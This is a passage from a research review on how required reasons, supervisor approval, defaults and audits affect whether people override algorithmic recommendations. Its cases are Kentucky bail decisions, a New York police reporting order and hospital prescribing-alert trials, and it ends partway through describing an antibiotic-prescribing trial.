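# How required reasons, supervisor approval and default settings affect whether people override algorithmic recommendations

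## What makes overriding costly, and what an override rate can show

Courts, welfare agencies, lenders and hospitals use software that recommends what to do in individual cases, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, pay a benefit, grant a loan or discharge a patient. Often a staff member still makes the decision and may override the recommendation. The recommendation is the proposed action ("detain"), not the score or prediction behind it ("high risk"). An override is a decision by the responsible staff member that differs from the recommendation, and the override rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that staff override.

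Organisations often make it harder to reject a recommendation than to accept it. Suppose a caseworker in a housing office opens an application for an emergency payment, and the screen shows the recommendation "refuse" above two buttons. Clicking "accept" closes the file and opens the next one. Clicking "reject" opens a text box where the caseworker must type a reason. The file then goes to a team leader, who must sign before any money goes out. The caseworker has full authority to disagree, but doing so takes perhaps ten minutes, rather than a second, and may mean a conversation with the boss.

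Friction is the extra time, effort or personal risk that a procedure imposes on people who override a recommendation rather than accept it. It can prevent careless or ill-founded overrides, but it can also lead to rubber-stamping, which is approving recommendations regardless of whether they are right.

### Five devices

The housing screen combines a one-sided reason requirement with supervisor sign-off. Staff must explain an override but not an acceptance. A more senior person must also approve the override before it takes effect, which adds delay and allows that person to refuse it.

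A third device is the default, the outcome that follows if the reviewer changes nothing. If a form arrives with "refuse" already ticked, doing nothing leads to refusal, even if changing the tick takes one click and no explanation.

The fourth device is a number that staff have to meet, either an override limit or an adherence target. An override limit is a number or range within which an organisation or regulator expects the override rate to stay. An adherence target is a performance goal for how closely staff decisions match the tool's output. The fifth device is auditing staff who deviate, which means that managers or inspectors check only the files in which someone overrode the tool.

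These devices differ in when they burden the person overriding and which overrides they burden most. Having to give a reason or get a signature is the same burden whether the override is wise or foolish. An audit adds little work at the time but has consequences later, mostly when the override turned out badly. Under a limit, the first override of the month may carry no penalty, while the one that exceeds the limit carries a large one.

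### When a reviewer overrides

Take a yes-or-no decision, and let p be the probability, in the reviewer's judgement, that the tool is wrong. Correcting an error is worth 1, and introducing one costs 1. Overriding then gains 1 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, which comes to 2p − 1 on average. If friction costs the reviewer c, in the same units, the reviewer overrides when

2p − 1 > c.

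Without friction, that means overriding whenever the tool is more likely wrong than right. At c = 0.3 the reviewer needs to be more than 65% sure of an error, and at c = 0.9 more than 95% sure. Once c reaches 1, even certainty is not enough. (Equal stakes are a simplification. If correcting an error were worth 3 and introducing one still cost 1, a reviewer without friction should override at anything above 25%.)

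Suppose a tool errs in 100 of 1,000 cases. The reviewer doubts 150 of the 1,000 cases and accurately estimates the probability of error, p, at 0.9 for 50 of them, 0.6 for another 50 and 0.3 for the last 50. These groups contain 45, 30 and 15 errors. The other 10 errors are among the 850 cases the reviewer did not doubt, so nobody will catch them at any level of friction.

| Friction cost c | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Errors remaining |
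|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At c = 0 the reviewer overrides the first two groups, which removes 75 errors and adds 25. At c = 0.3 the reviewer no longer overrides the middle group, because the average gain of 0.2 per case is less than c. Overriding that group would have corrected 30 errors and added 20, so the office ends up with 10 more errors than at c = 0.

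The outcome got worse, but a manager who looked only at the overrides would see an improvement, because 90% of them are now right, up from 75%. At c = 0.9, the reviewer approves all 50 files in which the recommendation is 90% likely to be wrong.

The example so far assumes that the reviewer's doubts are well founded. Suppose instead that the reviewer still believes p is 0.6 in the middle group, but the tool is wrong in only 20 of those 50 cases, and the other 10 errors are among the cases that raised no doubt. Without friction, the reviewer still makes 100 overrides, but now 65 are right and 35 wrong, and 70 errors remain. With c at 0.3, the reviewer accepts the tool's recommendations in the middle group and 60 errors remain, so the same friction now reduces errors.

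In both versions, the override rate falls from 10% to 5% and the remaining overrides look better than the old ones. Those two figures don't show whether the friction helped. That depends on how good the discouraged overrides would have been, and the override log doesn't record cases where someone considered overriding but didn't.

### When the recommendation itself carries a penalty

A recommendation can discourage people from overriding it even when they don't have to fill in a form. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this effect. Its running example is a judge who can jail a defendant (the safe choice) or release them (the risky choice). The judge incurs one loss for jailing someone who would have caused no trouble and another for releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear. The second error also brings an extra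 personal penalty if the recommendation was to jail.

If a failed release and an unnecessary detention each count as a loss of 1, the judge should release anyone whose risk, given everything the judge knows, is 50% or less. An added penalty of 1 for a failed release against the recommendation lowers that cut-off to about 33%, and a penalty of 2 lowers it to 25%. On the same evidence, a judge who puts a defendant's risk at 40% would release the defendant without a penalty but detain them with either one.

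It follows that with a larger penalty, the decision-maker follows the recommendation at least as often, and usually more. Decisions get worse or stay the same, because the decision-maker acts less on information unavailable to the tool, such as how a defendant answered questions in court. In some settings, giving a recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a tool should sometimes return "don't know", so that the person faces no penalty in the cases where the tool has least to offer.

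The main model resembles an audit, since it penalizes only deviations that turn out to be mistakes. A judge who is certain can still override freely. A second version puts a flat penalty on every deviation, and with equal stakes of 1 it reduces to the rule above, 2p − 1 > c. But under this version, a judge may follow a recommendation despite knowing it is wrong. Required reasons and signatures look more like the second version.

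McLaughlin and Spiess point to audits, malpractice suits and the awkwardness of having hired a poor performer against the advice of a test as possible sources of such a penalty. They also cite Alex Albright's study of bail decisions, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks. The penalty is likely to be greater for wrongly releasing a defendant against a recommendation than for wrongly jailing one, because nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved outside. For the same reason, many overrides are impossible to score afterwards.

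The model is theoretical, and its pessimistic conclusion depends on a stated assumption that, apart from the penalty, the decision-maker wants what the organisation wants. If the two already disagree about how bad each mistake is, a penalty for deviating may improve decisions. It may also help when the decision-maker has the right aims but makes bad estimates, like the overconfident reviewer in the housing office.

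### The power to override and its use

Laws and official guidance tend to require that a person be able to override a recommendation, which is a much weaker condition than requiring that a person review it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green objects that any nominal human involvement satisfies the rules in the first group, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding someone to click "accept".

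The objection to the other two groups applies even if staff do use their discretion. Green reads the research as showing that people are bad at telling good algorithmic output from bad, deferring to wrong advice and rejecting sound advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead, and Green counts the resulting rise in detention as harm. We therefore can't infer from a formal power to override that anyone reviews the recommendations, or from frequent overrides that review improves anything. Green notes an exception, an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in which staff caught many of the algorithm's errors.

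Taken at face value, this evidence suggests that if most overrides do damage, a procedure that discourages them should help. Green does not draw this conclusion, and lists written justification and supervisor approval for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Green instead proposes requiring agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that people can actually oversee it.

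Regulators have moved some way towards asking whether human involvement is meaningful. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, even if a person pressed the button. Some years earlier, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO said that reviewers need both the authority to override and the confidence that they won't be penalised for doing so. Requiring reasons only for overrides adds friction but is not exactly a penalty, while an adherence target in an annual appraisal is much closer to one.

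### A police order without an algorithm

Evidence on what happens when an organisation suddenly demands reasons is easier to find outside research on algorithms. Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, studied an order that the New York Police Department issued on 5 March 2013. Before the order, officers recorded street stops on a form with short fields and tick boxes. They were also supposed to note the details in their own notebooks, but did not have to hand those notes in. The order told them to photocopy their written account of why they had stopped each person and give the copy to a supervisor after every shift. The requirement was one-sided because officers who stopped nobody did not have to write anything.

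The order came one day after lawyers suing the city had asked a court for much the same reform, which they had not expected to get. Officers therefore had little chance to adjust in advance. Mummolo used an interrupted time series design, looking for a jump at the date of the change and assuming that nothing else relevant shifted that day. The data covered about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon, so each suspicion can be checked against whether the officer found one.

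Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of stops for suspected weapons. That share immediately rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Estimates of the fall in these stops range from about 31 to about 121 a day, and the smallest are not statistically significant. The number of stops that turned up a weapon did not detectably change on the day of the order, so officers had apparently dropped the stops least likely to find anything.

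A fall in the number of stops probably doesn't explain this, because stops had already dropped sharply in 2012 and the share that found weapons had barely moved. The records also don't suggest that officers began filing their failed weapon stops under a different suspected crime. Mummolo also interviewed six officers, a small and unrepresentative group, and several described the order as a signal of scrutiny from above. "They're really watching us now," one remembered thinking. On this account, the writing mattered mainly because a supervisor would read it, so the order is as much a case of audit as of required reasons.

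In New York, friction seems to have removed the weak stops and kept the good ones, but the starting point was unusual. Many officers said that in the 2000s they risked punishment for reporting too few stops, and more than 96 of 100 searches for a weapon found none, so many stops could be cut with little loss. McLaughlin and Spiess allow that a penalty may help in this situation, because the people deciding were not weighing the two kinds of mistake as the public would. New York also seems to have had few useful stops just below the line, whereas the housing office had useful overrides there.

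The finding is also short-term. Weapon recoveries fell to low levels in later years, but a court ruling against the city, a new mayor and a new police commissioner came in between, so Mummolo cannot tell whether the order contributed to that decline. He found no evidence that the order closed the racial gaps in how often stops led to weapon recoveries.

### Reading an override rate

If staff override 1% of recommendations, they may be catching every error from a tool that errs in 1% of cases, but if the tool errs in 10%, they let through at least 90 wrong decisions in every 1,000. The override rate therefore means little until someone has measured the tool's errors independently of the staff who approve its output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight of software built by AI, compares the override rate with the measured error rate and concludes that an operator who never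 overrides a machine with known errors is not reviewing. That conclusion is a little too strong for small samples, since a reviewer who has seen 50 cases from a tool that errs once in 1,000 has probably had nothing to correct. It also doesn't quite fit the reviewer at c = 0.9, who was in a sense reviewing but did not report the result.

Checking whether a tool's low override rate is justified takes a fair number of audits. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses the rule that supporting a claim of an error rate below q requires about 3/q independently audited cases with no errors. Its own 140 error-free documents support an error rate below 2.1%, with 95% confidence. An agency would need about 3,000 error-free audits to show that a tool errs less than once in 1,000 cases.

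A high override rate doesn't prove good review either. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested how concern for one's image affects the use of AI advice. Participants in the treatment group followed the advice 4.5 percentage points less often, although they knew it was right 85% of the time. When they overrode it, their own answers were right about 25% of the time.

The most direct sign of rubber-stamping is that reviewers approve errors as readily as correct outputs. Measuring this requires cases with known right answers, which are usually planted. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for revising a short proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones, a gap of 16 percentage points.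 A second, randomly assigned group also had to write a reason for every decision. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions and 41% of the flawed ones, a gap of 45 points.

The students had to justify accepting suggestions as well as rejecting them, so the result does not support requiring reasons for only one of those choices. Extra clicks alone made almost no difference, since about 31% of the students who judged the suggestions one at a time accepted all eight, compared with 32% of those who had an "accept all" option. The trial cannot separate the effect of giving a reason from that of the time it takes to write one. Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones, and half of the suggestions were bad, a much higher share than most reviewers would encounter.

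Time spent per case is easier to collect, and a short time can be a sign of poor review, though some cases are easy. Among the students who gave no reasons, those who accepted everything took a median of 53 seconds over all eight suggestions, and the rest took 121. Too little time can also cause poor review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are expensive, cites research on patent examiners. When a promotion cut the hours they had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less valid. The paper turns this into a test that an agency can run before anyone reviews anything. The agency multiplies the number of cases by the time a proper review needs, then compares the result with the hours that staff have. At ten minutes a case, 1,000 cases need about 167 hours, so a team with 40 hours will skip or skim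 most of them, however conscientious it is.

Boilerplate reasons are the weakest of these signs. Students who accepted all eight suggestions typically wrote a few words, and sometimes pasted the same words under several suggestions. But Tao and colleagues also found students who correctly rejected every flawed suggestion with the identical phrase "Not really necessary", which doesn't show how much thought they gave each one. The sign is weaker still when staff must give reasons only for overrides, because acceptances then carry no text and an auditor can find boilerplate only in the files of staff who disagreed with the tool.

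## Bail in Kentucky: a preset recommendation and a spoken reason

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to give a reason when they overrode a bail recommendation. The requirement was very light. Judges gave the reason to a court officer by telephone, two words were enough, and they didn't need anyone's approval.

Bail sets the terms on which a defendant can leave jail before trial. If the judge requires money and the defendant can't raise it, the defendant stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay the $7,500 the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Judges can also release people without taking any money, either on a promise to return to court or on an unsecured bond, which *Disparate Justice* (Kentucky Center for Economic Policy) defines as a sum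 the defendant owes only after missing a court date.

### The call to the judge

Kentucky judges usually decide bail by phone, because many people live far from a courthouse. Elsewhere in the United States, judges commonly decide it at a hearing in person. Albright (2025) describes the Kentucky routine in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviewed the defendant at the jail and called a judge within 24 hours. The officer described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided within a few minutes, without the defendant on the line.

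Before the call, the officer filled in a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, and the answers added up to between 0 and 24 points. More points meant a higher predicted risk that the defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. A pending earlier case counted for 7 points. A past failure to appear, past misdemeanour convictions and a history of drug or alcohol abuse counted for 2 each, so a defendant with all four scored 13. A past conviction for a felony, a more serious crime, would have raised the score to 14. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the score.

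House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade in which the number of people behind bars in Kentucky had risen sharply. The checklist stayed the same, but officers and judges now had to discuss the defendant's risk level during their call, where previously they could leave it out. The law also recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls "lenient bail", for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges had to give the officer a reason, such as "flight risk", only if they overrode the recommendation by demanding money or ordering detention.

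Kentucky law requires, rather than recommends, release without payment for some defendants. Under Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options*, the court "shall order" it for a defendant who poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear for trial and is unlikely to endanger others. But the court decides whether a defendant meets these criteria, so a judge who said "flight risk" was presumably finding that the duty did not apply. For some drug charges, the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) also required a judge who refused release to document the reasons in a written order.

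The new recommendation was much more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate levels, which carried a recommendation of lenient bail, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases before the law. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend it for scores below 4, rather than below 14. If judges had decided cases as before, they would have overridden the recommendation in about 69% of the cases that carried it.

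### How much judges changed

Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases from 18 March 2011, when Kentucky last adjusted the checklist, to 30 June 2013, just before a different tool replaced it. The outcome is the first bail decision in each case. House Bill 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright left those offences out.

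One of Albright's two designs, differences-in-differences, compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change over the same period in a group it doesn't affect. High-risk defendants are the comparison group, because judges received no recommendation for them before or after June 2011. Their chances of lenient bail barely changed, so judges had not become more lenient with everyone. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about 50%, though an appendix table gives 16 or 17 points. The rate rose by 10 to 20 points at every risk score from 0 to 13.

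This design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Albright found no sign that they were diverging beforehand, but had less than three months of earlier data to check.

The other design, differences-in-discontinuities, uses only defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is almost the same risk as one with 14, but after the law only the defendant with 13 points had a recommendation of lenient bail. At that line, the rate of lenient bail jumped by 12.7 percentage points. Not all of the jump is due to the recommendation, because the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the jump was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old jump from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points.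 Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so the recommendation raised the rate by about 40% for people near the line.

That would establish the size of the effect if judges had always heard the risk levels. But the law also made hearing them compulsory, so a judge who had never asked for them before June 2011 would have been reacting to two new things at once. Albright therefore looks at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation is lenient bail on both sides.

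| Jump in lenient bail, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate rather than high risk (score 13 or 14) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low rather than moderate risk (score 5 or 6) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If every judge heard the label after the law, its full effect at the lower line is 9.9 points. Before the law, the effect was 7.9 points, or 80% of that, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases and that the label was new in the other 20%.

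At the upper line, some of the 6.2 points may come from judges who had just started to hear "moderate" or "high". The label could have added at most 6.5 divided by 0.8, or about 8.1 points, there, assuming felony convictions made no difference. Subtracting a fifth of that, 1.6 points, from 6.2 leaves 4.6. The recommendation itself therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points to a base of 16%, which Albright rounds to an increase of 30–40%. This range accounts for uncertainty about the labels but not for sampling error, and the estimates from before the law are noisy because they rest on so few cases.

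Albright also checked defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of 0, who made up 7% of cases. A judge on the phone would see at once that they were low risk, so the label would have added little. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%. I doubt that new information about risk could explain that increase.

### Cover for a mistake

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made one kind of mistake cheaper for the judge. In her model, a judge who releases someone without money bail takes the blame if that person then offends or misses court. A judge who sets money bail takes no such blame. Jailing people still has some cost to the judge, so the judge sets money bail when

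(chance of misconduct) × (blame for it) > (chance that money bail leads to jail) × (cost of jailing).

Suppose the right-hand side is 2 and the blame for a failed release is 10. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 20%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame to 5, the cut-off rises to 40%, and a defendant with a 30% chance is released without money bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". This reduced blame for mistakes made in line with a recommendation is the counterpart of the extra penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess modelled for mistakes made against one.

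Most judges were already hearing the risk level before the law took effect, and the recommendation followed mechanically from that level. If recommendations mattered only because they convey predictions, adding one should have changed nothing. But lenient bail rose substantially, so Albright rejects this purely informational account.

That result counts against one alternative explanation but not others. Judges may have followed the recommendation to comply with a statute, whether or not they worried about blame. They may also have learned something from the recommendation. The labels ranked defendants without showing how likely any of them was to offend, so a judge could have taken the law as a sign that "moderate" was safer than it sounded (although this would not explain the change for defendants with a score of 0). Albright's own wording has become broader. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic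 Recommendations*, an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) credited "reputational cover", while in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright refers to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

Some evidence from outside Kentucky suggests that judges respond to the prospect of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that bail judges facing a competitive partisan election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Albright also cites a study of US immigration detention in which releases halved after a tool stopped recommending release, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

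### Cover or the spoken reason

The liability account leaves out the reason requirement, which could have produced some of the same shift. Albright treats the requirement's effect as negligible, but the study can't test that. The requirement and the recommendation began on the same day and applied to the same defendants, those with scores below 14, so no comparison can separate their effects.

Giving a reason took only a few seconds on the phone. If c in the housing office rule, 2p − 1 > c, counted only that time, it would be so small that it should affect only judges who were almost undecided, and it would take a great many of them to move lenient bail by 15 points. But even a short reason can be hard to give. A judge who had been setting money bail out of habit would have to name a risk to an officer who had just read out a clean record.

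In Albright's figures, judges demanded money or ordered detention for 40% of defendants with a score of 0 before the law, and the law cut that share by 14.8 points, or more than a third. For defendants with a score of 13, the share was 82% before the law and fell by about one eighth. Harsh decisions therefore fell most, proportionally, where they were hardest to justify, as one would expect if having to give a reason filtered out weak overrides. But the liability model predicts much the same pattern, because a judge needs less protection from blame to release someone who is unlikely to offend.

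A better test would compare places that introduced the same recommendation with and without a reason requirement. Drug cases might offer a partial substitute, since the same law placed a heavier requirement on judges by making them write an order, but Albright does not report those cases separately.

### Overriding after the law

Judges gave lenient bail to about 46% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, up from 31%. They still overrode the recommendation in roughly 54% of the cases where it was made, always with a harsher decision.

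In slides for a talk on the study, Albright breaks the decisions down by race. After the law, 36.7% of Black defendants and 46% of white defendants received lenient bail. If judges had followed every recommendation, the figures would have been 91.5% and 94.8%. Judges must therefore have overridden at least 60% of the recommendations for Black defendants and at least 51% of those for white defendants. Black defendants were less likely to receive lenient bail than white defendants with identical scores, so differences in scores don't fully explain the gap. Judges who saw a higher share of Black defendants also responded less to the recommendation. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a response 3.8 points smaller, about a quarter of the overall effect. Albright tentatively suggests that a recommendation may give judges less protection from blame in some counties than in others.

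The study doesn't show whether the overrides were good, because it doesn't compare misconduct among the people judges released with misconduct among those they might have released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), which studied bail judges in another setting, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

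The shift in Kentucky also faded. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the same law before Albright did, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), but looked at all the changes together. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that the rate of release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessment became mandatory, close to Albright's figure. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

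This is hard to reconcile with the liability account, since a lasting reduction in blame should have a lasting effect. Perhaps the law gave judges less protection from blame once it was no longer new, or perhaps judges learned that nobody would question "flight risk" as a reason. Kentucky also switched to a different risk tool in July 2013, which may have contributed to the later decline. Albright's data stop just before the switch, so they can't show whether it did.

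Who hears the reason probably matters too. The New York police officers had to give their reasons to a supervisor, and several felt watched. Kentucky judges gave theirs to a pretrial officer who had no power to refuse the decision. The law still moved about 15 in every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants from harsh to lenient bail, which is a lot for a recommendation that a judge could dismiss in two words. Even so, judges dismissed the recommendation more often than not.

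## Hospital prescribing: trials of warnings, required reasons and defaults

Kentucky introduced its bail recommendation and its reason requirement on the same day, so nobody can tell how much effect the requirement had by itself. Hospital trials come closer to a controlled comparison because researchers randomly assigned clinicians to face more or fewer obstacles when prescribing.

Most of this evidence concerns drug warnings. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows a warning if it finds a known hazard. The software follows fixed rules, so the results may not apply to tools built on machine learning. In the bail calls, a Kentucky judge heard the recommendation before deciding, whereas a doctor has usually chosen a drug by the time the warning appears. The warning is in effect a recommendation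 to drop the order, and the doctor overrides it by going ahead.

### What clinicians put in the reason box

Clinicians dismiss most of these warnings, even where the software prompts them for a reason. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by a US government health agency, cites an analysis of 23 studies in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. At one American academic hospital, 169 types of alert fired more than 5 million times, and clinicians overrode about four in five of these alerts.

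Staff often give no useful reason for overriding a medication alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia, where staff could pick one of eleven reasons from a menu or type their own. They picked nothing in 38% of overrides. In another 43% they picked "physician approved override", which records that a doctor agreed but not why. They typed something in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, and about two-thirds of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

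Doctors' reasons for overriding warnings seem more credible in another study. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of drug interaction warnings. For a third of those overrides they said they would monitor the patient, for 27% that they would adjust the dose, and for 26% that the patient had already tolerated the combination. They gave no reason for 13%.

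All three are good clinical reasons if they are true. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared a sample of overrides in American primary care with the patients' notes. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 44%. Doctors could override the warning by selecting this reason, and nobody checked whether they then monitored the patient. The researchers judged about a third of the overrides inappropriate. Even among the 121 appropriate overrides in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, the notes showed monitoring in only 43.

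A reason box can still be useful to the people who design the warnings. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 60% of the warnings. Many said they would first repeat the blood pressure measurement, a sensible step before changing a drug. Others typed that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended medicine, or that another doctor was handling the problem. A hospital can use these comments to find where its rule is wrong or its warning reaches the wrong person, but they don't discourage bad overrides.

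Even if doctors override 90 warnings in 100, the other ten may still prevent mistakes. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. But following a warning isn't always good for the patient. In one of those studies, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

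### A warning that was hard to get past

A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss, while a hard stop blocks the action until someone else permits it. Brian Strom, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, led randomised trials of two warnings, one stricter than the other, that both fell between a soft stop and a hard stop. Both warnings concerned warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding when taken with some other drugs.

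The milder warning appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin together with a common kind of anti-inflammatory painkiller. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared a version that clinicians had to answer with a standard one that they could ignore. AHRQ counts the version requiring an answer as a soft stop and reports that it was not effective.

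The tougher warning concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls it a "nearly hard stop" because overriding it was possible but deliberately inconvenient. Clinicians saw a pop-up message that the order could not go through. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could then either enter one specific reason, preventing a type of pneumonia, or phone the pharmacist.

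The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals. Strom's team randomly assigned about 2,000 clinicians, nearly all of them junior doctors, to the near-hard stop or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who had ordered both drugs. The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the warning.

| Group | Warnings analysed | Drug not reordered within ten minutes | Override rate |
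|---|---|---|---|
| Near-hard stop | 194 | 57.2% | 42.8% |
| Usual practice | 148 | 13.5% | 86.5% |

The near-hard stop halved the override rate, a far larger effect than the soft stop's. The ten-minute window probably favours the near-hard stop somewhat, since a pharmacist's call could have changed an order after that. The measure also counts every abandoned order as a good result, but Penn Medicine says that prescribing the two drugs together is sometimes warranted, for instance in patients with HIV, and that about 300 patients a year receive both at its hospitals.

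In the near-hard stop group, two patients who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin got the drug late. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, and the trial ended early because of them. None of the four was harmed, but David Bates, a drug safety specialist, wrote in an editorial that the delays to the antibiotic were especially worrying. It is the best drug for some serious infections, and Bates thought going without it was riskier for these patients than taking it with warfarin.

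The university's ethics board had originally objected to the trial because its members were so sure the near-hard stop would help that they thought it wrong to withhold it from the control group.

Strom attributed the delays to clinicians getting distracted and never making the call, whereas under the housing office rule the reviewer deliberately decides against an override. A clinician who was sure the patient needed both drugs could intend to phone the pharmacist, then answer another call and forget. The order was blocked in the meantime, so by default the patient went without treatment. A required step that people may forget to finish can therefore stop even the best-founded overrides, along with weak ones, especially on a busy ward.

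Hospitals that use several levels of warning see a similar pattern. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital where reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and mandatory alerts stopped 97%. But the levels covered different kinds of problem, and doctors may have been more willing to drop the prescriptions the hospital considered most dangerous. Strom's trial of a near-hard stop avoids this difficulty because both groups faced the same drug combination.

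A hard stop can also improve a hospital's figures without helping its patients. At a 652-bed hospital in New York State, staff were ordering tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, in patients who were taking laxatives. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts*, report that a soft stop did not lower the hospital's infection rate, even though for six months a physician contacted everyone who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test. The rate fell only after a hard stop prevented staff from ordering the test for patients on laxatives.

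But the infection rate counts positive tests, so it tends to fall when a hospital tests fewer people. Some of the patients on laxatives may really have been infected, and the study does not report how many infections staff missed because of the hard stop. It also compares one hospital before and after each change, with no control group. The hospital had a financial interest in the result, because American hospitals can face penalties for high rates of this infection.

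### When a nurse has to wait for someone else

Phoning a pharmacist is a way of getting a second person's permission, and nurses often need permission from two people. Many wards keep medicines in locked, computer-controlled cabinets. Before a nurse takes out a drug, a doctor prescribes it and a pharmacist checks the order. In emergencies, nurses can use the cabinet's override function to skip the pharmacist's check.

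*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent overrides in non-urgent cases. One study it covers links them to inconveniences such as queues at the cabinet, and others point to confusion about when the rules allow an override. One proposed remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions promptly, which implies that nurses sometimes override because the order is late.

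The comparison with drug warnings is loose, since these nurses are waiting for a prescription and a pharmacist's check, not for permission to depart from a recommendation. Still, it suggests that people will bypass a slow sign-off if they have a quick way to do so. Patients in Philadelphia waited because there was no quick way around the sign-off, whereas nurses at the cabinets have one and use it, so the pharmacist never sees some of the orders that most need checking.

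In the Saudi records, permission took even less effort to record. Some of the few intelligible typed reasons were phrases such as "allowed by doctor", which suggests that someone other than the doctor typed them. Users could also pick "physician approved override" from the menu with a click, whether or not a doctor had looked at the warning.

### Antibiotics and a reason in the patient's record

In one trial, adding a box for doctors to enter their reasons did change what they prescribed. Daniella Meeker and colleagues, who published the trial in 2016, wanted to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for coughs, colds and similar infections. According to Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), most antibiotic prescriptions in the United States are for acute respiratory infections, and roughly half of those are for infections that antibiotics won't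 improve.

The trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles and ran for 18 months. All of them received some education about prescribing guidelines. Practices were then randomly assigned to none, one, two or all three of the following:

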